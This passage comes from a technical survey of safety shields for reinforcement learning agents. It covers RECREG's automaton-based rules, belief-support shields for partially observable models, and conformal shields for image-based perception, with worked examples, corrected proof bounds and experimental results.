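| Driving on a road with a speed limit | 23.0; 1.00 | 22.8; 1.00 | 22.9; 0.97 | 22.9; 0.00 |
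| One-legged hopping robot | 1,000; 1.00 | 1,000; 1.00 | 1,005; 0.98 | 624; 0.00 |

In seven of the ten tasks, the shield earned the highest reward of any method that was always safe, though it tied in two of them. Goodall and Belardinelli tested DMPS without disturbances or sensor noise, which made its test easier. The shield's low reward in the first row shows that staying safe can still mean giving up a lot of reward.

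The perfect scores apply only to the end of training. Violations occurred early on because the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates were not yet accurate. The guarantee holds only once the model is well calibrated, which requires real experience. Until then, the shield may approve a dangerous action because the estimated uncertainty is too low. Training the neural policy is less of a problem because it happens inside the learned model, where accidents do no harm, but the final policy was still unsafe without the shield.

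### Rules about the order of events

The rule that the pole must always stay within a range can be checked from its current tilt, but other rules depend on what happened earlier. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies recovery-based shielding to regular safety properties, which are safety rules that a finite automaton can monitor. Such an automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them depending on what happens at each step.

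One of their examples comes from the submarine game *Seaquest*: after picking up a diver, the submarine must surface within 30 steps. For a limit of three steps instead of 30, the automaton looks like this:

| Current state | If the submarine surfaces | If it stays underwater |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | No deadline | 3 steps left if it picks up a diver, otherwise no deadline |
| 3 steps left | No deadline | 2 steps left |
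| 2 steps left | No deadline | 1 step left |
| 1 step left | No deadline | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated |

RECREG combines the state of the game with the state of the automaton, so a submarine with 20 steps left is in a different state from one at the same position with two steps left. The rule becomes "never enter a state marked as violated", which a shield can handle like any other safety rule. But the automaton for 30 steps has 32 states, so there can be up to 32 times as many combined states as game states.

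Unlike the Gaussian process shield, RECREG doesn't need a backup policy in advance. It trains one to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule, while a separate task policy learns to earn rewards. The shield allows the task policy's action if the probability of a later violation is below εₜ, assuming the backup policy takes over after that action. The submarine can therefore explore further as long as the backup policy could still get it to the surface in time.

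RECREG has three versions, and their guarantees start at different times. If the transition probabilities are known, the shield can calculate the risks exactly and protect the agent starting at the first step. The model-based version estimates the probabilities by counting transitions, so its guarantee holds only after it has collected enough data. The model-free version learns the risk of each action directly, and the theorem guarantees correct decisions only in the limit as experience grows without bound.

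The model-based guarantee can require a huge amount of data because the agent must try every action in every state many times. For 100 states, five actions, a 30-step lookahead, a permitted error of 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, the formula in the proof gives about 1.4 billion trials of each action in each state (own calculation). These would include actions that cause a violation, which the shield is supposed to prevent. The convergence theorem has the same problem because it assumes that the agent tries every action infinitely often. We can therefore infer little from these results about how many accidents happen during learning.

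### Gaps in RECREG's risk accounting

Even with exact probabilities, the main safety theorem needs a small correction. It assumes that the backup policy's initial risk is below ε and that the later allowances εₜ sum to at most ε. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the first step carries an unavoidable risk of 0.049. Since no action meets an allowance of 0.01, the shield calls the backup policy, and 4.9 percent of runs fail. In the next step, the surviving runs may take an action with a risk of 0.009, which brings the total to about 0.058 and exceeds ε. The proof counts either the initial risk or the later allowances, but a run can incur both, so the correct bound is 2ε. A designer could keep the total within ε by reserving part of it for the initial risk.

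Dividing the allowance equally between all steps is very strict, so Goodall and Belardinelli carry over what the agent has not used. At each step, they deduct only the risk of an immediate violation and adjust the remainder to account for the agent's survival. This can permit too much risk on other branches. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and an action leads left or right with equal probability. The left branch has an unavoidable risk of 0.2, and the right has none. The action's total risk is 0.1, so the shield allows it. No risk has been deducted yet, so an agent that arrives on the right still has its full allowance of 0.1 and may use it. If it does, the total risk is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

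In experiments with known probabilities, RECREG mostly stayed within its limits. Goodall and Belardinelli found that it earned higher rewards in all four environments than the method in which agents allocate safety levels to possible next states, apparently because choosing an action is easier to learn than choosing an action and a full set of levels. In a video streaming task, RECREG was safe in 95.1 percent of episodes against a requirement of 96 percent, a difference within the reported error. The model-based version reached 98.5 percent in a bridge-crossing task that required 99 percent. These figures come from the last 100 training episodes, so they don't show how safe the agents were earlier.

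For *Seaquest*, Goodall and Belardinelli replaced the tables of probabilities with DreamerV3, a neural network that learns to predict the game from its images. Before each action, the shield simulates 512 futures and calls the backup policy if more than about 1 percent of them break the rule. With the 30-step rule, unshielded DreamerV3 had 17.9 violations per 10,000 steps and an average score of 2,440. Adding the shield reduced violations to 2.5 and raised the score to 2,700. An earlier shield of the same type had slightly fewer violations (2.0) but a lower score (2,480).

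This version gives no useful guarantee for a whole game, because an allowance of 0.01 per step adds up to 270 over the maximum 27,000 steps, and a meaningful limit must be below 1. The neural network's predictions may also be wrong. A 2026 proposal for "foundation world models" would connect general learned models of this kind with formal verification, but it is so far only a research programme.

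### When the backup policy or the smoothness assumption is wrong

Suppose the robot's backup policy removes only 30 percent of the tilt at each step instead of half. A tilt of 3 degrees can then become 0.7 × 3 + 1.5 = 3.6, so the range from −3 to 3 degrees is no longer an invariant set. The shield still counts the robot as fully recovered once it reaches this range and does not check what happens afterwards. The Gaussian process may eventually learn how the backup policy really behaves and stop approving risky movements. But when a check fails, the shield can still only switch to the same faulty backup policy.

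Computing a correct backup policy also requires knowledge the agent is supposed to lack. For the hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli computed the backup policy from the simulator's dynamics. Even then, the verified invariant set was so small that the shield intervened at every step. The robot stayed safe throughout and earned 1,000 points for staying healthy, but the neural policy never controlled it.

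With RECREG, a poor backup policy is less dangerous in itself, because a shield that estimates the policy's risk correctly will allow fewer actions. The danger comes from underestimating that risk or looking too few steps ahead. RECREG assumes that any unacceptable risk becomes visible within a fixed number of steps. For example, a shield with a 30-step lookahead would classify a submarine as safe even if it had 50 steps of oxygen left and no way to the surface.

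The smoothness assumption fails when the dynamics change abruptly, as when a robot's foot hits the ground or a car drives onto ice. A Gaussian process with data from dry road on both sides of an icy patch may predict normal braking on the ice with great confidence, because its uncertainty depends on how close the data are and nothing in the data indicates a sudden change.

The adaptive train shield has a similar weakness if the slope of the track is unknown. Suppose the designer assumes that the slope's effect on acceleration changes by at most 0.001 per metre. A measurement from 50 metres back then needs an extra margin of 0.05. If the track suddenly steepens and the effect changes by 0.3 over those 50 metres, the bound is wrong by 0.25. The safety budget of 10⁻⁶ does not cover this error because it accounts only for measurement noise.

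The guarantee can also fail when conditions change during a run, because Feng and colleagues treat the unknown quantities as constant and the shield replaces a bound only with a tighter one. If the train measures its brakes on dry rails and it then starts to rain, the shield keeps the old guaranteed rate of 0.80 even if new measurements suggest 0.6. At the lower rate, a train travelling at 20 metres per second would need 333 metres to stop, but the shield would still calculate 250.

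## Shields for agents that cannot observe the full state

The train and the pole-balancing robot had incomplete models of how their actions worked, but they could measure their own position or tilt. A robot in a dark building may have a complete model of its moves but be unable to tell which room it is in. A classical shield cannot help this robot, because the shield has to look up the current state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a shield that works with the set of all states the agent could be in.

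### Partially observable models

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state. It adds a set of observations and the probability O(z | s) of receiving observation z in state s. Two states can produce the same observation, so the agent needs to remember earlier observations and actions to tell them apart.

If the agent knew all the probabilities, it could calculate its belief, which is the probability of being in each state given everything it has seen and done. Carr and colleagues use only the belief support, the set of states whose probability is above zero. After action a and observation z, the old support B becomes

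B′ = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′) > 0 }.

The new support contains every state that the agent could have reached from the old support and that could have produced the observation.

Suppose a robot starts in one of two corridor cells, A and B, that look the same. Cell A has an exit to the east and a lamp-lit dead end to the north. Cell B has a drop to the east and a dark cell to the north, with a second exit beyond the dark cell. The robot's belief support at the start is {A, B}, so the shield blocks the move east. Moving north is harmless from both cells, and the robot then sees either the lamp or darkness.

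| What the robot has done | Belief support | Move east |
|---|---|---|
| Started in a corridor | {A, B} | blocked |
| Gone north, seen the lamp and come back | {A} | allowed |
| Gone north, seen darkness and come back | {B} | blocked |

The robot sees the same corridor in all three cases, so a shield that used only the current observation would always have to block the move east. As with a classical shield, the probability of being in B makes no difference, even if it is one in a million.

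When an agent cannot observe the full state, its shield has to classify belief supports, the sets of states the agent could be in, because checking each state separately is not enough. Suppose a robot could be in either of two cells and has to move at once because the floor is giving way. Only east is safe in one cell, and only west in the other. The robot could escape from either cell if it knew which one it was in, but without knowing, it has no safe move. The shield's winning region contains the belief supports from which some policy, using only what the agent has seen and done, meets the specification with probability 1. The shield permits an action only if the next belief support will also be in the winning region, whatever the agent observes.

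If the model is correct, the true state is always in the support, and the induction argument for classical shields also applies to supports. The agent therefore stays safe from the first step of training, over a run of any length.

### Reaching the goal

A robot could avoid falling down the drop by never moving, but then it would never get out of the building. Carr and colleagues therefore use a "reach-avoid" specification, which requires that the agent have probability 0 of entering a bad state and probability 1 of eventually reaching a goal state. The shield also keeps the agent out of dead ends, where it could stay safe but could no longer be sure of reaching the goal.

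Even so, the agent might walk back and forth forever between safe cells. The theorem therefore assumes a fair policy, meaning that if the same situation keeps recurring, the agent keeps trying every allowed action in it. A policy that gives each allowed action a positive probability is fair. An agent with a fair policy reaches the goal with probability 1, but the number of steps has no upper limit.

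A small change to the example shows how long this can take. Suppose the floor south of the lamp is slippery, so the robot sometimes slides into B instead of returning to A. Its support after each return is {A, B}, and the shield never permits the move east. The robot still gets out eventually, when it slides into B, goes north, sees the dark cell and takes the second exit. If it slides 1 percent of the time, it needs 100 trips from the lamp on average.

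### What the designer has to know

The designer has to specify which transitions and observations are possible in the POMDP (its graph) and the states where the agent may start. The shield doesn't use the exact probabilities, so it is the same whether the robot slides 1 percent of the time or 30 percent. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) gives this robustness as one reason to study specifications that must hold with probability 1.

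A missing transition is much more serious than a wrong probability. If the designer leaves the slide out of the model, the calculated support after a return from the lamp is {A}. The shield then permits the move east, and 1 percent of the time the robot is in B and falls, without warning because B looks just like A. Other omissions are easier to detect. If the robot's wheels spin on the way north and it is still in the corridor, its observation fits none of the states the model allows at that point. The support is then empty, and the software could at least stop the robot.

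Carr and colleagues prove that a shield that only has to avoid bad states remains correct if the model includes transitions that never happen in reality, so a designer who is unsure whether the floor is dry can include the slide. But for reaching the goal, their theorem requires the exact graph. If the model includes the slide and the floor is dry, a robot that starts in A will go back and forth to the lamp forever.

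The model must also include every observation possible in each state. If a passing headlight can make the dark cell look like the one with the lamp, the designer has to allow for it. This is a problem for a neurosymbolic agent because a neural network may mislabel almost any image. Strictly speaking, the network's outputs would then never rule out a state.

### Too many sets to list

A POMDP with 20 states can have up to 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty belief supports (own calculation). The number is often much smaller, because all the states in a support must fit the latest observation. If the 20 states form four groups of five and each group has its own observation, there are 4 × 31 = 124 possible supports. The number is close to the maximum when most states look alike, as in a maze where the agent notices only traps and the exit.

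Carr and colleagues compute their shields with a method from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020). The underlying problem is EXPTIME-complete, so any exact algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. The method avoids listing all supports by looking for simple policies first. It uses a logical formula to describe a policy that chooses actions from the current observation alone, never reaches a bad state, and always has a path to the goal. A satisfiability solver, which searches for values that make a formula true, then finds such a policy if one exists.

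In the example with the dry floor, the solver might first find the policy "go east in a corridor, south at the lamp and north in the dark". This works from {A}, the lamp cell and the dark cell, but not from {A, B}, where no policy without memory works. If the robot always goes north in a corridor, it goes north again after returning from the lamp, and if it ever goes east, it may fall.

In the next round, the solver can treat the sets it has already found as shortcuts to the goal. From {A, B}, the robot goes north once and then follows the known policy from wherever it arrives, so the solver adds {A, B} to the winning region. The solver repeats these rounds until it finds nothing new.

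Every non-empty subset of a winning support is also winning. For example, a plan that works when the robot could be in A or B also works when it is certainly in B. The software therefore stores only the largest winning supports, which keeps the description of the winning region compact. Junges and colleagues report that the method can handle POMDPs with billions of belief supports. The method may miss some winning supports, in which case the shield is stricter than necessary but still safe.

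### Why limiting the risk is harder than ruling it out

Guaranteeing a small risk is not necessarily easier than guaranteeing no risk. Shields that keep a run's total risk below a limit depend on the minimum risk of each state, which software can calculate in an ordinary MDP. For a POMDP, the corresponding question is whether any policy keeps the probability of ever reaching a bad state below a limit such as 0.05.

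Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that questions of this kind are undecidable over an unlimited run, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly for every POMDP. Their result covers models in which the agent has to avoid certain states, as well as approximate versions of the problem. *The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* (2011) extends a simpler proof to safety conditions in probabilistic automata, which are equivalent to POMDPs where the agent always receives the same observation.

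The question about zero risk is decidable because an algorithm can in principle go through all of the finitely many belief supports. A risk limit depends on the belief itself, and there can be infinitely many beliefs. For example, a series of unclear observations might lower the probability of being in B from 0.5 to 0.4, then to 0.33 and so on, while the support stays {A, B}. This explains why the calculation for supports no longer works, although it doesn't prove undecidability.

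A run with a fixed number of steps has finitely many histories, so software can calculate the lowest achievable risk, at least for short runs. If the probabilities are known, it can also calculate the risk of a given policy with finite memory. However, if that policy has a risk of 0.08 and the limit is 0.05, no general procedure can determine whether another policy meets the limit when the run has no fixed length.

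Some specifications are undecidable even when they must hold with probability 1. Earlier work proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent can satisfy a specification such as "from some point on, never enter the workshop again". Chatterjee and colleagues show that the problem becomes decidable if the agent has only finite memory, as any real agent does. They also show that remembering only the belief support may not be enough to satisfy such specifications, although it is enough for the reach-avoid rules that Carr and colleagues use.

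### Training with and without the shield

Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six simulated domains:

| Domain | Task | What the agent cannot fully observe | States | Time to compute the shield (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Leave a maze with fixed traps | Its starting cell and how far it moves | 37 | 2 |
| Refuel | Cross a grid without crashing or running out of energy | Its position and battery level | 270 | 6 |
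| Rocks | Deliver a valuable rock and avoid dangerous ones | Which rocks are dangerous | 331 | 19 |
| Evade | Reach a door before a faster robot catches the agent | The robot, when it is far away | 4,232 | 142 |
| Intercept | Catch a robot before it leaves | The robot, when it is out of view | 4,705 | 116 |
| Avoid | Reach a goal without meeting patrols | Where exactly the patrols are | 5,976 | 167 |

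The experiments used five learning algorithms: REINFORCE (a basic policy gradient method), PPO, deep Q-networks (DQN), double DQN, and a version of soft actor-critic with memory. REINFORCE trained for 5,000 episodes and the others for 100,000 steps. The violation counts below are for REINFORCE, averaged over the six domains. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
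|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

The unshielded agent broke the rules in 63 percent of its training episodes. The shielded agent had no violations, as the theorem predicts, because the shield's graph matched the simulator exactly. This result confirms that the software works, but it is not evidence about environments where the graph might be wrong.

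In the two settings where the shield did not stay on, it was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. The 1,867 violations in the sudden switch-off setting must therefore come from the remaining 4,000 episodes, a rate of about 47 percent (own calculation), which is not much better than the rate for the agent that never had a shield. The agent whose shield was suddenly switched off had learned to rely on it and had no experience of what happens when it takes a blocked action.

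Carr and colleagues phased the shield out by applying it with a probability that gradually fell from 1 to 0. The agent occasionally took a dangerous action, received the penalty, and learned to avoid such actions itself. The result was far better, although the count of 27 violations during learning is low partly because the fading shield still gave the agent some protection. Even this agent had some violations, and no theorem guarantees its safety, although the paper's abstract says that agents "remain safe" after shielded training. Carr and colleagues recommend switching the shield off mainly where it is too cautious and entering a bad state would be unfortunate but not critical.

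### Learning speed

The shield also helped agents learn, mainly by preventing accidents that would have ended their episodes early. In Obstacle, an agent choosing moves at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, the same agent reached the exit after about 47 steps, so a learning agent would receive the reward for success from the start.

Carr and colleagues tested whether part of this benefit comes from the extra information in the belief support by giving the support to agents with and without a shield. The support helped both, but less than the shield did. In Obstacle, a shielded agent with only the basic observations learned much better than an unshielded agent that received the observations, the support and a list of the actions the shield would allow. Knowing the support also did not make unshielded agents safe, since it describes where the agent may be but not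 where its actions may lead.

The gains varied between domains. In Evade, the shield rarely intervened, and the moves it blocked were very unlikely to cause a collision. The shield raised a random agent's chance of reaching the door from about 1 percent to 8 percent, but REINFORCE learned only slightly better with it. In Intercept, DQN and double DQN struggled to find the best policy even with a shield.

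In Refuel, the shield could reduce reward when episodes were very short. The rover's movements are uncertain, so it can sometimes get across in under 13 steps, at the risk of emptying its battery. The shield sends it back to recharge instead, so in very short episodes the shielded rover ran out of time and earned less than the unshielded one. It caught up in longer episodes because it had more chances to be lucky. This is a practical limit of the goal guarantee, which holds only if the run can continue for as long as necessary.

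### Larger models and unknown graphs

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) proposes using the same winning regions to also protect an agent that plans its actions during the run. But computing one region for a whole model soon becomes too slow. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) split the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and compute a shield for each. If the agent could be in more than one part, it may take only actions that all the relevant shields allow.

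On a 10 by 10 version of Obstacle, this reduced the computing time from 598 to 55 seconds. For a version of Intercept with 49,235 states, the partial shields took 4,601 seconds to compute, while the computation of a single shield had not finished after 100,000 seconds. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu describe the new limit as two orders of magnitude higher, but among the models whose size they list, the largest that worked with a single shield has 10,368 states, so the increase is closer to a factor of five.

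Agents with partial shields had no violations. They succeeded in 75 percent of runs during training, compared with 90 percent for agents with a single shield, and both groups reached 95 percent after training. The proof shows that no permitted action leads to a bad state, but not that there is always a permitted action. For example, the robot on the collapsing floor has no permitted move if its two possible cells belong to different parts of the model and one shield allows only east while the other allows only west. A single shield would have kept the robot out of this situation.

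The 2025 method still assumes that the designer knows the graph. In 2026 work on robust shielding by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, one version of the shield instead learns which transitions are possible. The designer supplies only a minimum probability for every possible transition. If the minimum is 0.01, for example, a given transition has less than a 1 percent chance of going unseen in 459 independent trials (own calculation). The shield could still miss rarer transitions, so the guarantee depends on that minimum being correct.

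But their method is for MDPs, where the agent can see which state it has reached. The robot in the corridor cannot learn about the slide just by counting, because it sees the same corridor after each trip south from the lamp, whether it is in A or B. It would have to infer the slide from later observations, such as finding the dark cell when it expected the lamp. Until then, its shield could wrongly allow it to go east.

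## Conformal shields: allowing for errors in learned perception

Nobody can list in advance every output that a neural network might give in each state, although the designer did this for the observations of the robot in the dark building. A proof that a car always stops in time for a red light is of little use if the network classifies the light as green.

### A proof with a margin for detection errors

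*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to extend formal proofs to agents that observe only images. Its system, VSRL, is the rejection-based shield that Yang and colleagues later used as a baseline. An object detector extracts the positions of dangerous objects from each image. The shield then checks the agent's action against rules from a proof in differential dynamic logic, which the adaptive train shield also uses. If the action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a random safe one. The policy still receives the whole image, so the detector can ignore objects that matter only for the reward.

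The proof assumes that the detector never misplaces an object by more than a distance ε, and the shield subtracts ε from the measured distance. In the earlier example, a train at 20 metres per second needed 241 metres of free track to accelerate. If the detector can be off by two metres, the measured distance has to be at least 243 metres.

Hunt and colleagues prove that every state in a run of any length is then safe, from the first step of training. They also assume that the model of the dynamics is correct, that the starting state is safe, and that every state the agent reaches by acting safely has at least one safe action. The table shows median results from at least four training runs per task.

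| Task | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting some objects and avoiding others | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Following another vehicle | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clearing up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the last task, hitting an obstacle creates new messes that the agent can clean up for extra reward, so an unshielded agent may benefit from accidents.

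The weak point is the assumption about ε. Hunt and colleagues trained the detector on synthetic images made by pasting one picture of each object onto a background, and tested in visually simple environments. On a real road, nobody could name a margin that holds for every image. The detector also discards any object it gives a probability below 0.5, and a margin does not help with a missing object.

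The proof also requires the detected positions to move as the model predicts. If the detector places a parked car one metre too far away in one image and one metre too close in the next, the car seems to jump two metres, which a model of stationary obstacles does not allow.

### From one guess to a set of states

Conformal prediction replaces the absolute margin with a measured error rate. This statistical method turns a network's output into a set of possible states that contains the true state with a probability the designer chooses. It works with any network but needs labelled examples that the network has not trained on. These examples must be exchangeable with the images the network will see later, meaning that every ordering of the combined images is equally likely. Independent images from the same source meet this condition.

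Suppose a plane on a taxiway can be at the left edge, in the centre or at the right edge. An engineer collects 19 images with known positions and scores each as 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true position, so a high score means a bad reading. To miss the true position at most 10 percent of the time, the engineer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 18th as the threshold, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If the two highest scores are 0.70 and 0.92, the threshold is 0.70. For each new image, the set contains every position to which the network assigns a probability of at least 0.30.

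Suppose also that every action is safe in the centre, but that the plane must steer right at the left edge and left at the right edge. A shield that permits only actions that are safe for every position in the set then works as follows:

| Network output (left edge, centre, right edge) | Set | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03, 0.95, 0.02 | centre | all |
| 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | left edge, centre | steer right |
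| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | all three positions | none |

The error rate follows from how the scores rank. A new image's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores, so it is one of the lowest 18 with probability 18/20, or 0.9.

A lower miss rate requires more data. With K images and a miss rate of δ, the engineer takes the score with rank (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. If this rank is higher than K, no such score exists, and the set has to include every state. An informative set therefore requires K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, as Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) derive in their survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. A miss rate of 5 percent requires at least 19 images, and a rate of 1 percent requires at least 99.

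The chosen rate is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new images. With 19 calibration images and a target of 90 percent, the engineer has about an 8 percent chance of getting a threshold whose real success rate is below 80 percent (own calculation). Lindemann and colleagues also describe versions with a separate confidence level for the calibration data. Requiring 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 percent raises the minimum number of calibration images from 99 to 299 (own calculation).

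The rate is also an average over states. If the plane is at the right edge in only 5 percent of images, the network could miss that position every time and still stay within a 10 percent limit.

### What the conformal shield guarantees

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, start with a shield for an agent that always knows its true state. Like TempestPy, this shield permits an action if its risk over a fixed number of steps is at most a threshold, λ. When the agent must instead infer its state from images, it predicts a set of possible states, and the conformal shield permits an action only if the first shield would permit it in all of them. These sets resemble the belief supports of Carr and colleagues, but each comes from the current image alone and may exclude the true state with a small probability α.

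The guarantees differ between the two shields:

| Perception | Next action | Whole run of n steps |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | risk at most λ, by construction | risk at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, proved for runs that never get stuck |
| Learned, with conformal sets | risk at most λ with probability 1 − α, a stated aim | future work |

An agent is "stuck" when the shield permits no action. The run theorem does not cover this case, and Scarbro and colleagues show that a shielded agent can be almost certain to get stuck even with perfect perception.

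The bound for a run is also weak. With λ = 0.1, the strictest value in the experiments, it allows a risk of 0.96 over 30 steps. In the earlier three-state chain with a threshold of 0.2, it gives 0.49, although the true risk is at most 0.271. No general bound based only on λ and n could be tighter, because this one is exact in environments where every permitted action fails with probability λ.

Scarbro and colleagues state in their abstract that the construction results in "local safety" for learned perception, but they are more cautious in the main text. The one-step guarantee would follow if the calibration images came from the same distribution as the images the shielded agent sees, but they say that in practice the distributions differ. Even that guarantee would be optimistic, because it assumes perfect perception from the next step on.

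### Taxiing in simulation

Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated robot that stands in for a plane and must follow the centre line of a taxiway. A network uses camera images to estimate the robot's position and heading, which together have 15 possible values. The robot can go straight, left or right, and each command has the intended effect 90 percent of the time. The researchers collected 5,500 images by placing the robot at random positions, and used 825 of them (15 percent) for calibration.

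They then calculated the probability of failing, getting stuck or finishing for runs of up to 30 steps. They did this for an agent that picks the worst permitted action, one that picks at random and one that picks the safest. None of the agents was learning.

Conformal sets generally reduced failures compared with an ordinary shield, which uses the network's best guess. With sets that contain the true state 95 percent of the time, the agent rarely got stuck and in some settings finished more often than with the ordinary shield. At 99 and 99.5 percent, it failed less often but got stuck so often that it finished fewer runs.

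These figures come from a model checker, which used the frequency of each predicted set in the test images. The calculation treats perception errors at successive steps as independent given the true states, so the results would not reflect glare that confuses the camera for ten steps in a row.

Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck agent could halt, call a human or take another reading. Halting is reasonable for a plane on a taxiway but impossible for one in the air. Taking more readings until the shield permits an action gives the network more chances to miss the true state.

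### A hundred steps without a miss

A miss rate of 1 percent per image is too high for a run of 100 steps, because the step risks add up to 100 percent. To keep the chance of any miss during the run to at most 1 percent, the miss rate per step must be at most 0.01 percent, which requires at least 9,999 calibration images (own calculation). With the 825 images from the taxiing experiment, the lowest miss rate for an informative set is about 0.12 percent, which adds up to 12 percent over 100 steps (own calculation).

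The 9,999 images should also be independent. Successive images from one run show almost the same scene, so in the strictest case the designer needs one image from each of 9,999 runs.

The alternative is to calibrate on whole trajectories, as in an example from Lindemann and colleagues. A robot has to reach one target at step 5 and another at step 15, and its sensors measure both positions with some error. Each calibration example is scored by the larger of its two errors, so one threshold covers both. The planner then aims closer to the measured positions by the threshold amount. With the coverage level set to 95 percent, the threshold covered both errors in 94.7 to 96.3 percent of 500 trials, depending on the amount of calibration data.

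The score for a run of 100 steps is its worst reading. A miss rate of 1 percent then requires at least 99 calibration runs, and with exactly 99, the threshold is their highest score. In a new run of the same kind, all 100 sets contain the true state with probability at least 0.99. Combined with a classical shield, these sets would keep the whole run safe with the same probability, provided the agent can safely stop whenever the shield permits no action.

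The 99 runs contain 9,900 images, almost as many as before. But only the runs have to be independent, so ten foggy images in a row do not invalidate the calculation. The sets are not necessarily smaller. One terrible reading in any of the 99 runs raises the threshold for every step, and the shield may then block most actions. The guarantee also covers only 100 steps, so a longer run needs a new calibration.

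### An agent that changes its own data

Calibrating on trajectories requires runs from an agent that acts like the one in use. Calibrating on single images has a similar problem, because the agent's behaviour affects which images the network sees. Suppose the network misses the plane's position in 0.1 percent of images from the centre of the taxiway and 10 percent of images from the edges. If 95 percent of the calibration images come from the centre, the overall miss rate is about 0.6 percent. The agent then learns to take corners faster by using the edges, and spends half its time there. The miss rate rises to about 5 percent, although neither the network nor the threshold has changed.

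Every policy update during training can have this effect. Collecting new calibration data after each update is not enough, because the agent has to carry out the runs that produce the data before the new calibration exists.

Switching on the shield itself changes the policy. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an "endogenous" distribution shift and studies it in settings with several agents. For example, if a car keeps a larger distance because its predictions are uncertain, other drivers may move into the gap, which they never did in the calibration data.

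Scarbro and colleagues propose, but do not test, a loop in which they build the shield, collect new data with it in simulation, recalibrate and repeat. The loop might not converge. Large prediction sets could keep the plane near the centre, where the network is accurate. The next calibration would then produce small sets, which would let the plane return to the edges. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a proof that a similar procedure converges if a contraction condition holds, roughly that each round produces a smaller change than the one before. The proof does not guarantee the chosen miss rate after each intermediate update.

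### Carrying a calibration over to a new policy

One way to handle a change in policy is to keep the old threshold and add a margin. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) calculates this margin as an upper bound on how much a run's score can change from one policy to the next. Suppose the error stays below 0.5 metres in 99 percent of runs under the old policy, and the update can change the error by at most 0.1 metres for any starting state. A threshold of 0.6 metres is then valid for the new policy before the agent has used it. This suits a learning agent better than recalibrating afterwards, but someone has to prove the 0.1 metre limit. That is difficult with a camera, because a slightly different viewpoint can completely change a network's output.

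Another response is to reweight the calibration data. In the taxiway example, edge images make up 5 percent of the old data and 50 percent of the new, so each should count ten times as much. If the engineer estimates the factor as five, the set will be too small. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) shows how errors in the estimated weights reduce the probability that the set contains the truth. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which starts from a policy already known to be safe, the difficulty of computing such weights has limited the practical use of these methods, particularly for high-dimensional data.

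Weights are even harder to use for whole runs. If the new policy is 10 percent more likely than the old one to choose each action of a 100-step run, the run's weight is 1.1 to the power 100, or almost 14,000 (own calculation). A few calibration runs can then outweigh all the others.

*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) divides the state space into regions and calculates an error bound for each. The edge of the taxiway would then have its own threshold, regardless of how often the plane goes there. The method assumes that errors vary little within a region.

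The least demanding approach is to adjust the threshold during the run. In Lindemann and colleagues' version, the sets grow after each miss and shrink slightly after each success. This works for any sequence of data, but it guarantees only a long-run average miss rate. A rate of 1 percent over 10,000 steps allows 100 misses, which could all occur during one minute of fog. The agent must also learn the true state after each step to know whether the set missed it.

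### Estimating the errors for each state

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), two of the researchers behind the conformal shield, propose a different method in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. The method uses labelled images to estimate how often the network gives each output in each true state. These rates stay the same if a new policy merely visits some states more often. Because the data are limited, the method estimates a range for each rate and tracks all the beliefs about the current state that fit those ranges. It permits an action only if the action is safe with probability at least β under every such belief.

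In a small example, the plane is on the left with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise on the right. The network outputs "left" with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 when the plane is on the left and 0.2 to 0.4 when it is on the right. After the output "left", the probability that the plane is on the left lies between 0.54 and 0.87. If β is 0.5, the shield therefore permits an action that is safe only when the plane is on the left, but it blocks that action if β is 0.6.

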